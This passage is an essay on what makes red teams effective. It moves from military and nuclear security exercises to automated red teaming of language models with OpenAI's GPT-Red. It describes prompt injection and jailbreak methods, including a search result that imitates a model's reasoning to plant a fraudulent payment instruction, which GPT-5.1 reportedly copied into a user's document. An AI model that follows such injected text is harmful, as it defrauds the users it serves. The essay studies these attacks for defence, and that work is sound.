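# What makes red teams effective, and what carries over to AI attackers

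## What a red team does, and how a language model can do the attacking

A red team is a group of people, or more recently software, that attacks its own side's plan, defences or product to find the weaknesses before an enemy does. The defenders are the blue team. Formal exercises add a control cell, the staff who run the exercise, set the rules of play and decide what each move achieved. The rules cover what the attacker may see, touch and do, and what counts as winning. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the colours to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy.

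Organisations keep red teams because people judge their own work badly. In a book excerpt accompanying WBUR's *Succeeding By 'Thinking Like The Enemy'* (2015), Micah Zenko, then at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote that "you cannot grade your own homework". He said that people have ordinary biases when they assess their own decisions, and that employees adopt the preferences of their bosses and workplaces.

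The control cell can decide the result of an exercise. The Harvard Political Review's *Games Without Frontiers* describes an arrangement in which Blue and Red make their moves in separate rooms, and the cell feeds those moves into a computer and tells the teams what happened. During Unified Vision 2001, an American exercise, control told the red player, Paul Van Riper, that the United States had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried missiles. The blue commander had never known where they were, but according to War on the Rocks, the exercise assumed that future sensors would have found them. An exercise has free play when both sides choose their own moves and either can win. Scripting means fixing moves or outcomes in advance, whatever the players do, and the much larger Millennium Challenge 2002 also drew complaints about it.

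### Three jobs under one name

*Red Team* (Zenko, 2015) divides red teaming into simulations, alternative analyses and vulnerability probes. That is, a red team may play an enemy, argue against a plan or break into a system.

A red team tries to act as the enemy would. In 1962 the Pentagon held a war game about Vietnam, the first of a series called Sigma. Its red team said afterwards that it had played to win, even if that took years, while the blue team seemed to be playing not to lose. War on the Rocks treats the game, held two years before the Gulf of Tonkin incident, as a warning of a long war of attrition.

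A red team can argue against a plan without playing an enemy. The old model is the devil's advocate, the Vatican official who had to discredit candidates for sainthood. The Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, describes a modern case in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003). In 1998, a commission chaired by Donald Rumsfeld examined the same data on foreign missiles as the intelligence agencies had and came to different conclusions about the threat.

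Breaking in is the most literal of the jobs. The attacker tries to get over a fence, into a network or past a program's defences. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the US National Security Agency had teams testing classified systems this way in the 1980s.

Each job can fail in its own way. Someone playing an enemy may mirror-image, which means acting with their own side's habits instead of the enemy's. Someone arguing against a plan may be right and still change nothing, because the boss is free to disagree. A successful break-in is harder to dismiss because it shows that the weakness is real, but someone still has to decide to fix it.

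The distinction matters here because AI red teaming consists almost entirely of attempted break-ins, while much of the advice on human red teams is about argument. Zenko wrote in *Five Red Team Insights for Leaders and Practitioners* that what he had learned about leaders and dissent since his book came out applied mainly to red teams that support decisions, and less to those that attempt physical or computer break-ins. Majumdar and colleagues regret that AI red teaming has narrowed in this way. They want red teams to question an AI project from the start, including whether the problem needs AI, and they complain that companies mostly test a model they have already built.

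### From RAND to the Defense Science Board

American red teaming took shape at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that ran simulations for the US government during the Cold War. Two of its divisions built competing political-military games in the 1950s. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes their disagreement over whether international politics was a science that quantitative games could predict, or an art, with games a way to study intuition and judgement. The US military was formally using the term "red team" as early as the 1960s, for groups that modelled Soviet behaviour, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). The attacks of 11 September 2001 led to more red teams, including a CIA unit called Red Cell.

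The Defense Department had many red teams by September 2003, when the Defense Science Board reported on them, but the board's chairman called the department's record with them "mixed at best". His task force looked at experience inside and outside the department and listed what an effective team needs. The list has five headings, one of which covers two separate requirements, making six conditions in all.

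- **Culture.** The organisation has to tolerate internal criticism and preferably value it. The board thought this might matter most, and observed that the organisations in need of a red team often have a culture hostile to one.
- **Independence with accountability.** The team must not become subordinate to the programme it challenges. It must also answer to someone for being relevant, on time and discreet.
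- **A serious hearing.** Somebody has to consider the findings properly and be able to act on them in time. The board was careful to add that this does not mean accepting them. It put this demand and the previous one under the heading "top cover", meaning protection from senior leaders.
- **Close contact with the blue team.** The exercise is not a match to win or lose. Blue should come out of it with better skills or a sturdier design.
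- **Careful staffing.** Many talented people have the wrong temperament for the work. The board singled out imagination as a quality to look for.
- **Timing.** Leaders usually call for a red team too late, after the money has gone. A heavy-handed one that arrives too early can kill a promising idea.

Two of these conditions conflict, which the board saw as the source of most of the difficulty. A team that works closely with the defenders may come to share their outlook, while one that keeps its distance becomes "just another sideline critic". The missile defence programme had trouble with both close and distant teams. Some of its red teams had hardly any contact with the designers, and the countermeasures they described had little effect on the programme. Others needed a continuous exchange of detailed information with the designers, which the programme found hard to keep up.

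The board's best example of a team that lasted was the Navy's security programme for its missile submarines, which began in the early 1970s by looking for weaknesses that the Soviet Union might exploit. It had steady funding, access to the details of the submarine programme, freedom to criticise, and a senior official outside the submarine programme to report to, who could order corrections. In a missile defence project at an air base in New Mexico, small groups of young engineers without any classified information designed countermeasures to American defences, often building them with commercial electronics and standard machine tools. Several of their devices worked in flight tests, but the task force could not tell whether this work had much impact on the missile defence programme.

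Zenko's book *Red Team* gives six practices, most of which restate the board's. King's review of the book lists them: the boss must buy in; the team should be outside and objective while inside and aware; its members should be "fearless skeptics with finesse"; it needs a big bag of tricks; the organisation must be willing to hear bad news and act on it; and it should red team just enough, but no more. The bag of tricks and the limit on red teaming are new. Zenko wanted attackers to fit their approach to the case because a method that worked well once may be useless the next time. He wanted to limit red teaming because an organisation that constantly challenges itself gets nothing done.

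His later advice departs further from the board's. In *Five Things Every Leader Should Know About Red Teaming*, Zenko (2025) recommends starting as soon as anyone can evaluate the concept and reserving red teams for the most novel and consequential choices. He doesn't mention the risk of ending a promising idea too early. He also holds that nearly anyone can learn to be a proficient red teamer, which is hard to reconcile with the board's "unusually careful selection" and somewhat hard to reconcile with his own emphasis on fearless sceptics.

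These lists rest mostly on case histories. Zenko drew on seventeen cases and the experience of more than 100 practitioners, and the board drew on briefings, its members' own service and an appendix of historical examples. Cases tend to enter such collections because something went wrong, and the writer already knows how each one ended. The board's examples of failure are the Japanese preparations for Pearl Harbor and Midway. It also includes successes, but to find them it uses a broad idea of a red team, one that covers President Kennedy's advisers in the Cuban missile crisis. The board did not compare its cases with organisations that ignored its conditions and came to no harm. The histories are therefore good evidence that a team can fail in a particular way, but poor evidence of how often it happens. The extent to which Zenko and the board agree is some reason to trust the lists, though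 both drew heavily on the American military.

The advice also proved hard to follow. The Defense Science Board's *Capability Surprise* (2009) again urged the Pentagon to make red teaming "the norm instead of the exception" and to develop guides to best practice, which the board had already asked for in 2003.

### How one language model attacks another

In automated red teaming, one language model (the attacker model) writes, tries and refines attacks on another (the target model). *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) is the usual starting point for the idea.

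The attacker receives a goal and writes an attack meant to achieve it. The target responds, and a judge, which may be an ordinary program or another model, decides whether the attack succeeded. The attacker then uses the result to revise the attack and try again.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker model at OpenAI. The attacker's goal might be to make the target model post a secret key to an outside web address. It typically sees the user's latest message and the file or search result where its text will go. It saves a draft attack in a file and calls a tool that inserts the draft there and runs the target from that point. The tool returns a record of what the target did, feedback from judge models, and often the probabilities the target gave to each piece of text, so the attacker can tell when a draft nearly worked. The attacker can then edit a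 line of the draft or write a short program that generates variants. It submits a final version when it is satisfied or time runs out.

Automatic checks then reject any attack that breaks the rules of play. For example, the rules let an attacker control part of a web page that the target visits, but not how the target's search tool works. In all of this, software and judge models do the work of the staff officers in a control cell.

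The loop differs from guessing in bulk because the attacker revises its attempts. Wallace and colleagues tested the effect of revision using an attacker that they did not train further and a set number of calls to the target. They compared independent attempts with attempts in which the attacker could see how its earlier ones had gone. For the same number of calls, the attacker broke more of the test cases when it could see its earlier results, and the advantage was greatest when the number of calls was large.

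Many of these attacks are prompt injections, which are instructions planted in text that a model reads, meant to make it disobey its user or developer. They are possible because the developer's instructions and a stranger's web page both reach the model as text. Developers train their models to give system and developer messages priority over the user's messages, and the user's messages priority over anything a tool returns. The attacker tries to get the model to treat low-priority text as high-priority.

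In a direct prompt injection, the attack is in the user's own message. One family of test scenarios gives the target a secret PIN and orders never to reveal it, and the attacker, writing as the user, has to extract it. An indirect prompt injection is in material from a third party, and the user is the likely victim. In one example from Wallace and colleagues, a user wants a PDF agenda for a youth flag-football camp. The target searches the web, and a search result contains text that imitates the target's own reasoning, including a claim that the PDF has to tell people to wire all registration fees to a certain bank account. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, copied the payment instruction into the agenda, while the newer GPT-5.6 identified it as an injection and ignored it.

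A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker is the user, rather than someone deceiving the user. They may reword the request, present it as fiction, or begin with an innocent conversation about debugging software and steer it towards malware.

The usual measure for all these attacks is the attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that work or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt works. If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success and the attacker gets 100 attempts at a scenario, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. The success rate is then 1 per cent per attempt but about 63 per cent per scenario, so a target with a low rate per attempt can still be at high risk if a real attacker can keep trying. OpenAI publishes both kinds of rate.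 Wallace and colleagues use the rate per scenario when they compare revision with independent guessing, whereas the GPT-Red results that OpenAI added in August to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) are rates per attempt.

### GPT-Red

On 15 July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, an internal attacker model. According to the announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), human red-team exercises take a long time to design and run, and they cannot supply attacks in the volume and variety that training requires. GPT-Red learned by self-play, in which attacker and defenders train against each other. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6 to resist them, a method known as adversarial training. It had used earlier versions of the attacker to train previous models in the same way, beginning with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models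 it releases so that real attackers cannot use its skills.

OpenAI also intends to run automated red teaming continuously while GPT-5.6 is in use. Zenko, by contrast, recommended "just enough, but no more" because red teaming is disruptive. An attacker model uses computing time, but it need not take up anyone's time until it finds something.

GPT-Red has only partly replaced human attackers. OpenAI describes the approach as working "alongside human and third-party red-teaming", other safeguards and monitoring. Expert staff and external testers looked for gaps in GPT-5.6's safeguards, and the company used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that work across many forbidden requests. GPT-Red is strongest at prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that it has had less training on jailbreaks, images and attacks that unfold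 over several conversational turns. They also warn in a footnote against concluding that it is better than human red-teamers in every respect, since people may think of scenarios or classes of attack that it missed.

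## Choosing an attacker who does not depend on the defender

A red team can depend on the defender in four ways. The defender may pay it. The defender may control it, including by choosing its targets and deciding when it stops. The attackers may share the defender's assumptions because they trained in the same place. The attackers or their employer may also benefit if the defence passes. These dependencies can occur separately. For example, a consultant who has never met the defenders still wants to be hired again, and an insider with a secure job may think exactly as his colleagues do. Different dependencies also need different remedies. A separate reporting line reduces the defender's control over the team but doesn't change shared assumptions.

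### The mock attackers at American nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial nuclear plants in the United States, tests the plants' guards with mock raids called force-on-force exercises. The attackers try to reach and damage the equipment that keeps the reactor and its spent fuel safe. The NRC defines in advance the strongest attack that a plant must withstand, called the design basis threat, including the number of attackers and their weapons.

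Until 2001 the nuclear industry supplied the attackers for tests of its plants' security. They were guards from the plant under test, guards from other plants or police officers, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006). When the NRC rebuilt the programme after the attacks of 11 September, its pilot exercises showed that such teams did not always attack as well as a trained enemy would. In 2003 its staff looked for a better arrangement, but industry representatives told them they preferred to keep the existing one, because they feared that a single standing team would, with practice, become more dangerous than the design basis threat. That concern has some merit, since a plant only has to stop an attack of a defined strength, but it also meant that the defenders were lobbying for a less practised attacker.

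The NRC could have built its own team. Its staff estimated that it would need 40 full-time recruits, and the chairman thought that hiring and training them might take up to a year. The deadline was October 2004. The Department of Energy had also offered in writing to supply attackers, but NRC staff left the offer out of the paper on the commissioners' options. A section chief said he had mentioned the department in a briefing, but the chairman and two commissioners did not recall hearing of a proposal. The Inspector General thought the offer was viable and belonged in the paper. The commissioners decided to write standards for the attack force and let the industry recruit it.

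The industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, gave the job to the Wackenhut Corporation in June 2004. Wackenhut already guarded about half the country's nuclear plants. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the figure at 30 of 64 and told the NRC's chairman that the choice was "a blatant conflict of interest". Some NRC officials were surprised by the choice. The section chief who had drafted the options had imagined guards on loan from across the industry and had not considered that a security firm would get the contract.

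The arrangement looked poor on three of the four counts. The industry paid Wackenhut and could dismiss it at ten days' notice. The attackers were mostly plant guards by trade. Wackenhut also stood to lose if its own guards did badly, and it might profit by testing its competitors' sites harder. An NRC division director raised that last possibility as soon as he heard the news. Jim Wells of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, told a House subcommittee that the company's ties to the industry cast doubt on the attackers' independence. *Preliminary Observations on Efforts to Improve Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (Wells, 2004) also mentions a June 2003 exercise at Oak Ridge, a Department of Energy site in Tennessee, where the same company's guards had scored unusually well. Investigators found that guards there might have been cheating since the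 mid-1980s. The allegations included studying the attack plans beforehand and disabling the sensors that registered when a guard had been "shot".

The NRC's reply to the watchdog group relied on the remaining issue, who commanded the attackers. NRC (2004) pointed out that the Commission itself designed, ran and scored the exercises, and that its staff and contractors watched the attackers throughout. It also passed on three promises from the industry: the manager of the attack force would report directly to Wackenhut's chief executive, the force would include guards from sites that competitors protected, and nobody would attack their home plant.

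Two years later the NRC Office of the Inspector General found that these promises were voluntary and that the NRC had no power to enforce them. The trade association could check the rosters, but it had to rely on the chief executive's word about the reporting line. The NRC had also given out exercise dates much earlier than necessary, and a plant employee on loan to the association may have passed one date to his employer. In March 2006 the executive who ran the attack force, whose post was supposed to keep the force separate from the guards, moved to another operations job at Wackenhut.

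Still, the investigators found no exercise that the attackers had lost on purpose. They watched raids at San Onofre, Vermont Yankee and Oconee and saw no sign that the guards knew the plan. By then, about a third of the attackers came from other security firms. The attackers also sometimes won. *Nuclear Power Plants* (Wells, 2006) describes a raid in which they destroyed three of their four target components. At another site, they got inside the protected area in all three scenarios and may have reached their targets in two, but faulty laser equipment and poorly trained referees left the result uncertain. The plant's owner said it spent $37 million on security over the next six months.

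Those results make it unlikely that the attackers held back everywhere. They do not rule out that the attackers went easier on a particular Wackenhut site, and the Inspector General conceded that nobody could guarantee a complete separation between the company's two businesses. One commissioner reasonably argued that the real conflict of interest had been in the old system, in which a plant's own guards might play the enemy. The new attackers were better than the old ones, but the NRC's own team would probably have been better still.

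The clearest sign of industry influence came before any raid, while the NRC's threat analysts were still assessing the intelligence for the design basis threat. They took the industry's comments on a draft and made changes it had recommended, although the intelligence had not changed. The commissioners then removed two weapons that the analysts wanted to include. *Nuclear Power Plants* recommended that a different office deal with the industry, so that the analysts could judge the threat without hearing what it would cost to defend against. The NRC replied that it had consulted the industry during the analysis to move quickly after 11 September, and had since gone back to doing one after the other. Even an honest attack force could not have corrected this, because it could use only the weapons in the design basis threat.

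### Team B

Team B was independent of the people it criticised, and its members had been picked for their views. In the mid-1970s the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, believed that the official National Intelligence Estimates understated the growth of Soviet strategic weapons. It proposed that outsiders examine the same secret data to see whether it would support different conclusions. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, resisted the idea, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to it in 1976. Two of the three outside panels studied technical questions. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives, and it is the panel people usually mean by "Team B".

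The panel on Soviet aims did not rely on the intelligence analysts for its pay or opinions, but it did depend on its sponsors, because members of the advisory board helped choose who sat on it. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), concluded that the panel's make-up had predetermined the outcome. It thought the technical panels had done better because the two sides engaged in give and take, which was largely missing from the debate on Soviet aims. The agencies had made matters worse by sending fairly junior analysts to debate prominent and articulate outsiders.

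Three senators added separate views. Gary Hart called the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for an attempt to force gloomier estimates. Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that a one-sided panel was reasonable when the job was to find out why past estimates had been misleading. He said a similar exercise in 1962 might have used people who had doubted the "missile gap", an earlier American belief that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had refused to judge which side was right, and he could not see how anyone could assess an estimate's quality without asking whether it was accurate.

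The panel's chairman, Pipes (1986), made the same complaint eight years later in *Team B*. He compared himself to a doctor who diagnoses a fatal illness. The family may doubt the doctor's judgement, but no sensible person accuses him of wishing the patient dead. Pipes argued that a factual claim is true or false whatever the motive for making it. He wrote that in his large collection of press cuttings he could not find one article about whether the Soviet Union was in fact seeking nuclear superiority.

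That was a fair demand, but the later evidence went against him. In the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst, reviewed the declassified record and judged that virtually all of Team B's criticisms had proved wrong. The panel expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but it had 235. The panel also predicted a mobile missile defence that never appeared, and reported a relentless military build-up when Soviet leaders had just reined in their spending. American intelligence had found no sign of a Soviet programme for one kind of submarine detection, and Team B treated the lack of evidence as ominous.

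The sponsors had good reason to complain, though. In 1964 the official estimate was that the Soviet Union would have between 400 and 700 intercontinental missile launchers by the middle of 1970, but it had 1,371. After several years of such underestimates, it was reasonable to want outsiders to look at the data. But the board chose people who thought the estimates were too low, so there was nobody on the panel to object when its own estimates were too high. By then the official analysts were overestimating as well. From 1974 to 1986, every annual estimate exaggerated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its strategic forces.

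Team B still has admirers, mainly for its account of how analysts go wrong. NIPP's *From the Archives* (2025), published by an American defence-policy institute, credits it with exposing mirror-imaging and the habit of studying each Soviet weapon in isolation, and argues that American assessments still have some of these faults. Garthoff agrees that mirror-imaging misled the official analysts. They could not see why Moscow wanted so many medium-range missiles, which threatened Europe and Asia but not America, and at one point they expected about 250 launchers when there turned out to be 709. He adds that the critics of mirror-imaging overlooked this example. Even so, most of what Team B inferred from mirror-imaging was wrong.

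In response, the Senate committee wanted outside critics who broadly represented expert opinion, while Wallop wanted separate teams that would each make the best case they could and disagree openly. A balanced panel is less likely to have decided on its answer in advance, but it may also produce the kind of carefully hedged consensus that Wallop was complaining about.

### Does the attacker have to mean it?

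Choosing people who already disagree has some experimental support. In *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared discussion groups that had a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone was assigned to argue the other side. The sincere dissenter led the others to produce more and better solutions than the devil's advocate did, even when the devil's advocate believed what she was arguing. In related work that year, Nemeth and colleagues found that listening to a devil's advocate tended to make people think of more support for the view they already held.

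If this holds outside the laboratory, it counts against appointing somebody to play the sceptic. It matters much less for break-ins. The experiments measured how dissent affected listeners' thinking, whereas a defender can check an exploit by running it again and watching the secret key go to the wrong address. A working exploit works even if the person who wrote it was bored, hostile or paid by a rival. Pipes's argument that motives are irrelevant to truth therefore applies far better here than it did to Soviet intentions, which took years and many declassified documents to check. The technical panels of 1976 probably went better for a similar reason.

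A failed attack is harder to verify than a successful one because there is no exploit to run again. When a red team reports that it found nothing, everyone else has to trust that it looked hard and in the right places, and that nobody stopped it from succeeding. I expect dependence on the defender to do most of its damage in these cases. The Wackenhut dispute is consistent with this, since the critics worried about the plants that passed and nobody doubted the raids that the attackers won.

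Sincerity may matter again after the red team has demonstrated an exploit, because the team may still have to persuade developers that the threat is realistic. Developers can accept that an attack works and still argue that no real enemy would have the access it needs, or would bother to try it.

### When a bank may test itself

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, regulates this choice. Article 26 requires certain financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally at least every three years. Testers imitate the methods of real attackers against the firm's live systems. A firm may use its own staff as testers, but every third test must use external testers. Banks classed as "significant" under the EU's supervision rules, generally the largest, must always use external testers.

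Article 27 adds conditions for firms that test themselves. The authorities must approve the arrangement and verify that the firm has enough dedicated resources and has avoided conflicts of interest in designing and running the test. The firm must also get its threat intelligence, meaning the account of who might attack and how, from an outside supplier. I find this last condition the most interesting because it directly addresses the assumptions that internal testers share with the defenders. The NRC's trouble with the design basis threat arose because the defenders helped define the threat.

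DORA does less to make outside testers financially independent of the bank, which still hires them and can hire a different firm next time. But a regulator can enforce DORA, unlike the promises at the nuclear plants.

### An attacker from the target's own family

An attacker model has no salary or career to protect, so Zenko's warning that employees take on their bosses' preferences does not apply to it in that form. In training, GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack worked and nothing when an attack broke the rules, so its incentive was the reverse of Wackenhut's. But OpenAI still has a familiar conflict of interest, because it sells the target and gains when the target passes. It also sets the attacker's goals, computing budget and access, and chooses which models the attacker faces.

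GPT-Red is also closely related to the models it attacks. Wallace and colleagues started with the weights of GPT-5.5, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, and trained GPT-Red against OpenAI's earlier models, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used GPT-Red both to write training attacks for GPT-5.6 and to measure how well GPT-5.6 resisted. The nearest human equivalent is the nuclear exercise before 2001, when a plant's own guards could play the attackers.

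An attacker may benefit from being related to the model it targets. One of GPT-Red's best attacks imitates the target's own reasoning, as in the flag-football example, and a model that reasons similarly is well placed to write such an imitation. Being related can't be essential, though, because other researchers discovered the same attack independently.

An attacker and its target may overlook the same things. Two studies suggest that language models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Models from the same developer, or with the same architecture, had more errors in common. But the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when different companies had built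 them. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models improve, and that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves.

Neither study measured attacks. Two models that choose the same wrong answer in a quiz need not miss the same way into a company's email system, so applying the studies' results to attacks is an inference. GPT-Red's development provides some evidence against that inference. In an early run, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine fixed defender models, then tried the attacks it had found for each one on the other eight. Many failed to transfer, so the defenders did not all have the same weaknesses. This result doesn't cover weaknesses the attacker never looked for. If the two studies are a guide, using another company's model as the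 attacker would reduce the overlap but not remove it.

This makes GPT-5.6's good results harder to interpret. When OpenAI gave GPT-Red the scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, fewer than 4 per cent of its attempts on GPT-5.6 worked. The model may be very robust, or GPT-Red may produce few kinds of attack that GPT-5.6 has not already met in training. Human-written attacks help to decide between these explanations. GPT-5.6 resisted every one from the same competition, apart from one that the grader had wrongly counted as a success, which favours the first explanation. But people wrote those attacks before GPT-5.6 existed, so they could not adapt them to it, as a real attacker would.

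### Outside testers

Government institutes depend least on the defender for money. Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and neither sells the models it tests. They can also bring different skills. In September 2025 OpenAI described how the American centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. The testers exploited these ordinary software flaws and also hijacked the model itself, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day.

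The weakness of these institutes is that they depend on developers for access. OpenAI had given the British institute unpublished details of its safeguards, which allow a much more thorough test than the public could run. A company that grants such access voluntarily can also narrow it or grant it late. An institute may therefore judge independently while the developer still decides how much it can see.

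Contractors may get deep access, but they depend on the developer, which pays them and decides whether to hire them again. Their incentives also vary with how they are paid. A tester who earns a bounty for each working attack gains when the defense fails, but may be tempted to inflate small findings. A tester who earns a flat fee for a report due just before a launch has less reason to keep looking.

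*Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, which brings in universities, researchers and regional experts. This should help most with shared assumptions, since someone who knows another language or country may try things that would not occur to Microsoft's staff. It does less to reduce Microsoft's control over the attackers if Microsoft chooses the partners and the targets. Freedom to pick their own targets and publish what they find would be a useful sign that the partners are independent.

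A tester can also lose its independence after a customer has chosen it. On 9 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo, whose software helps businesses find weaknesses in AI systems during development. According to TechInformed's *OpenAI moves to bring Promptfoo into Frontier*, OpenAI said that more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies trusted the product. OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for creating and running AI "coworkers", once the deal closed. A business that used Promptfoo to test an agent built on Frontier would then get the agent and the attacker from one supplier.

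The arrangement clearly resembles Wackenhut's, but customers run the tests themselves, and Promptfoo's widely used testing tools are open source, so an outsider can read the code and see if a test has been removed. Nobody outside the nuclear programme could inspect its attack plans. An outsider would find it harder to notice a test that the new owner never writes.

A laboratory could follow the banks' timetable. It would use its own attacker for routine work, bring in an outside team with a different company's model at fixed intervals, and have outside specialists choose the goals every time. But GPT-Red is effective partly because OpenAI lets it see so much of the target's responses. An outside attacker without that access would be more independent but probably weaker, and a developer has commercial and security reasons not to grant it.

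## Setting rules under which the attacker can win

Even when an attacker is independent of the defender, the rules of the exercise can decide the result. The best-documented case is Millennium Challenge 2002, in which the American armed forces tested a new way of fighting. The red team, led by retired Marine lieutenant general Paul Van Riper, sank much of the blue fleet in the opening days. The control cell then restored most of the ships and gradually removed the red team's ability to win.

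### The promise of free play

Congress had ordered the exercise, which ran from 24 July to 15 August 2002 and cost $250 million. It involved 13,500 people at 17 computer simulation sites and nine sites with live troops. U.S. Joint Forces Command designed it to assess Rapid Decisive Operations, a concept meant to use better information to finish in weeks a war that would otherwise take months. The concept relied heavily on the "operational net assessment", which pooled intelligence from across the government and was supposed to show commanders how each of their actions would affect the enemy. Just before the exercise began, Garamone (2002) wrote in an official news story, *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories*, that combat is the wrong place to discover that a theory of warfare doesn't work.

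Van Riper had reason to want guarantees. After the 2001 exercise, in which the controllers assumed that his buried missiles had been destroyed, Joint Forces Command told Congress that the results had supported its ideas. Van Riper complained that they had not. Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, reports that Van Riper was then promised that the next year's event would be "a free play and honest exercise". Shortly before play began, General Buck Kernan, the head of the command, said publicly, "This is free play," and added that Red had the ability to win.

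The fullest account from the red side is Van Riper's memo, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002), which he finished on 12 August, three days before the exercise ended. It stayed secret for more than twenty years, until the Pentagon declassified part of it in response to a 2013 request (National Security Archive, 2024). Van Riper was not neutral, because he thought the concept dangerous before he played against it. But the memo reproduces several of the control cell's messages, with dates and times.

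### Nineteen ships or four

The scenario was set in 2007. Van Riper played a renegade general in a country resembling Iraq or Iran, and Blue sent him an eight-point ultimatum that expired on 27 July. He had tried twice to open talks, but when Blue kept moving ships into the Gulf, he decided to strike first.

While preparing, Van Riper avoided communications that American technology could intercept. Couriers carried the most sensitive orders, and control towers signalled to aircraft with lights instead of radio. On 26 July Red rehearsed the air attack with about two-thirds of the planned aircraft, and Blue did not react. When Red attacked, it fired missiles from land, from commercial ships and from low-flying planes while speedboats full of explosives rushed the fleet. Van Riper estimated that the attack was over in five or ten minutes.

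Zenko and Jones, the latter in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, both put the loss at 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier. The control cell recorded four ships destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare had judged the damage for the red side, and his list of losses included both kinds. Someone then discovered that, because of a fault in the simulation, Blue's missiles could not shoot down enemy missiles launched from aircraft. When the officer recalculated without any hits by air-launched missiles, only one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*, came off his list.

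Van Riper wrote that the control cell had reached its figure by working backwards from the smallest fleet Blue needed to carry on. He added that the control cell's rulings differed from the simulation's results in the same way throughout the exercise, at sea, on land and in the air.

### Taking the game away from Red

Some limits on Red were in place before the strike. From 9 p.m. to 9 a.m., Red could take no significant offensive action except in response to Blue. The control cell explained that it had too few people to run Blue's side of the simulation around the clock. Red had also planned to lay mines and attack shipping while American forces were traveling to the Gulf, but the control cell let those forces arrive unhindered. Later it turned down a request to have terrorists shoot down an American transport aircraft, because the computer processing Blue's deployment had too little spare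 memory to change the plan.

The control cell rewrote the night rules on 28 July and again at 3:40 the next morning. Van Riper counted three changes in three days. The last version said that on land, Red "will not initiate combat but Blue may". The message in the memo clearly favors Blue, although Zenko describes the night rule as a restriction on both sides, and it may have started that way.

The decisive change also came on 29 July, when the exercise director began sending orders to the officer playing Van Riper's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. Live troops were about to land, Blue had not yet cleared the way for them in the simulation, and the control cell wanted the simulated war to match the real schedule. A message that afternoon listed surviving Red missile units, including coastal batteries, that would now have their radars on. A missile unit with its radar on is easy to find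 and bomb. The units were to "illuminate and absorb expected BLUE strikes", although the controller who wrote the message worried that turning on the coastal batteries' radars "MAY BE OVERKILL". If Blue still failed to destroy the units, the control cell would switch them off.

Red also lost the weapon it considered most useful against a stronger enemy. On 29 July Van Riper announced that he would use sarin, a nerve agent, if Blue invaded the mainland the next day. The exercise director refused, saying that Van Riper's character would not do so. Van Riper replied in his memo that the command's own description of the character clearly included a readiness to use chemical weapons in that case. When Red asked again on 1 August, the reason given for refusing was that Blue's response would involve information too highly classified for the exercise. Two days later the control cell gave Blue's own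 senior adviser control over where Red kept its chemical weapons.

By August the control cell was deciding outcomes as well as setting rules. Blue's planners found on 5 August that they could not gather enough force to attack Red's garrisons on four disputed islands, so the control cell told Red to script a surrender on two of them. Blue had also been searching the simulation for the Red commander since 1 August without finding him. From 5 August Blue received his scripted location every day, until special forces killed him, as planned, on 9 August.

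Van Riper had already stepped down as commander, six days into the exercise, but stayed on as an adviser. He wrote in his memo that the result was "preordained from at least 31 July". Joint Forces Command agreed in its final report, which Zenko quotes, that Red's "free-play was eventually constrained to the point where the end state was scripted" and that the scripting "ensured a blue team operational victory".

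### The command's defence

Kernan and Major General Dean Cash, who directed the command's experiments, answered the criticism at a Pentagon briefing on 17 September. Their defence, recorded in the transcript *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), is better than most retellings suggest.

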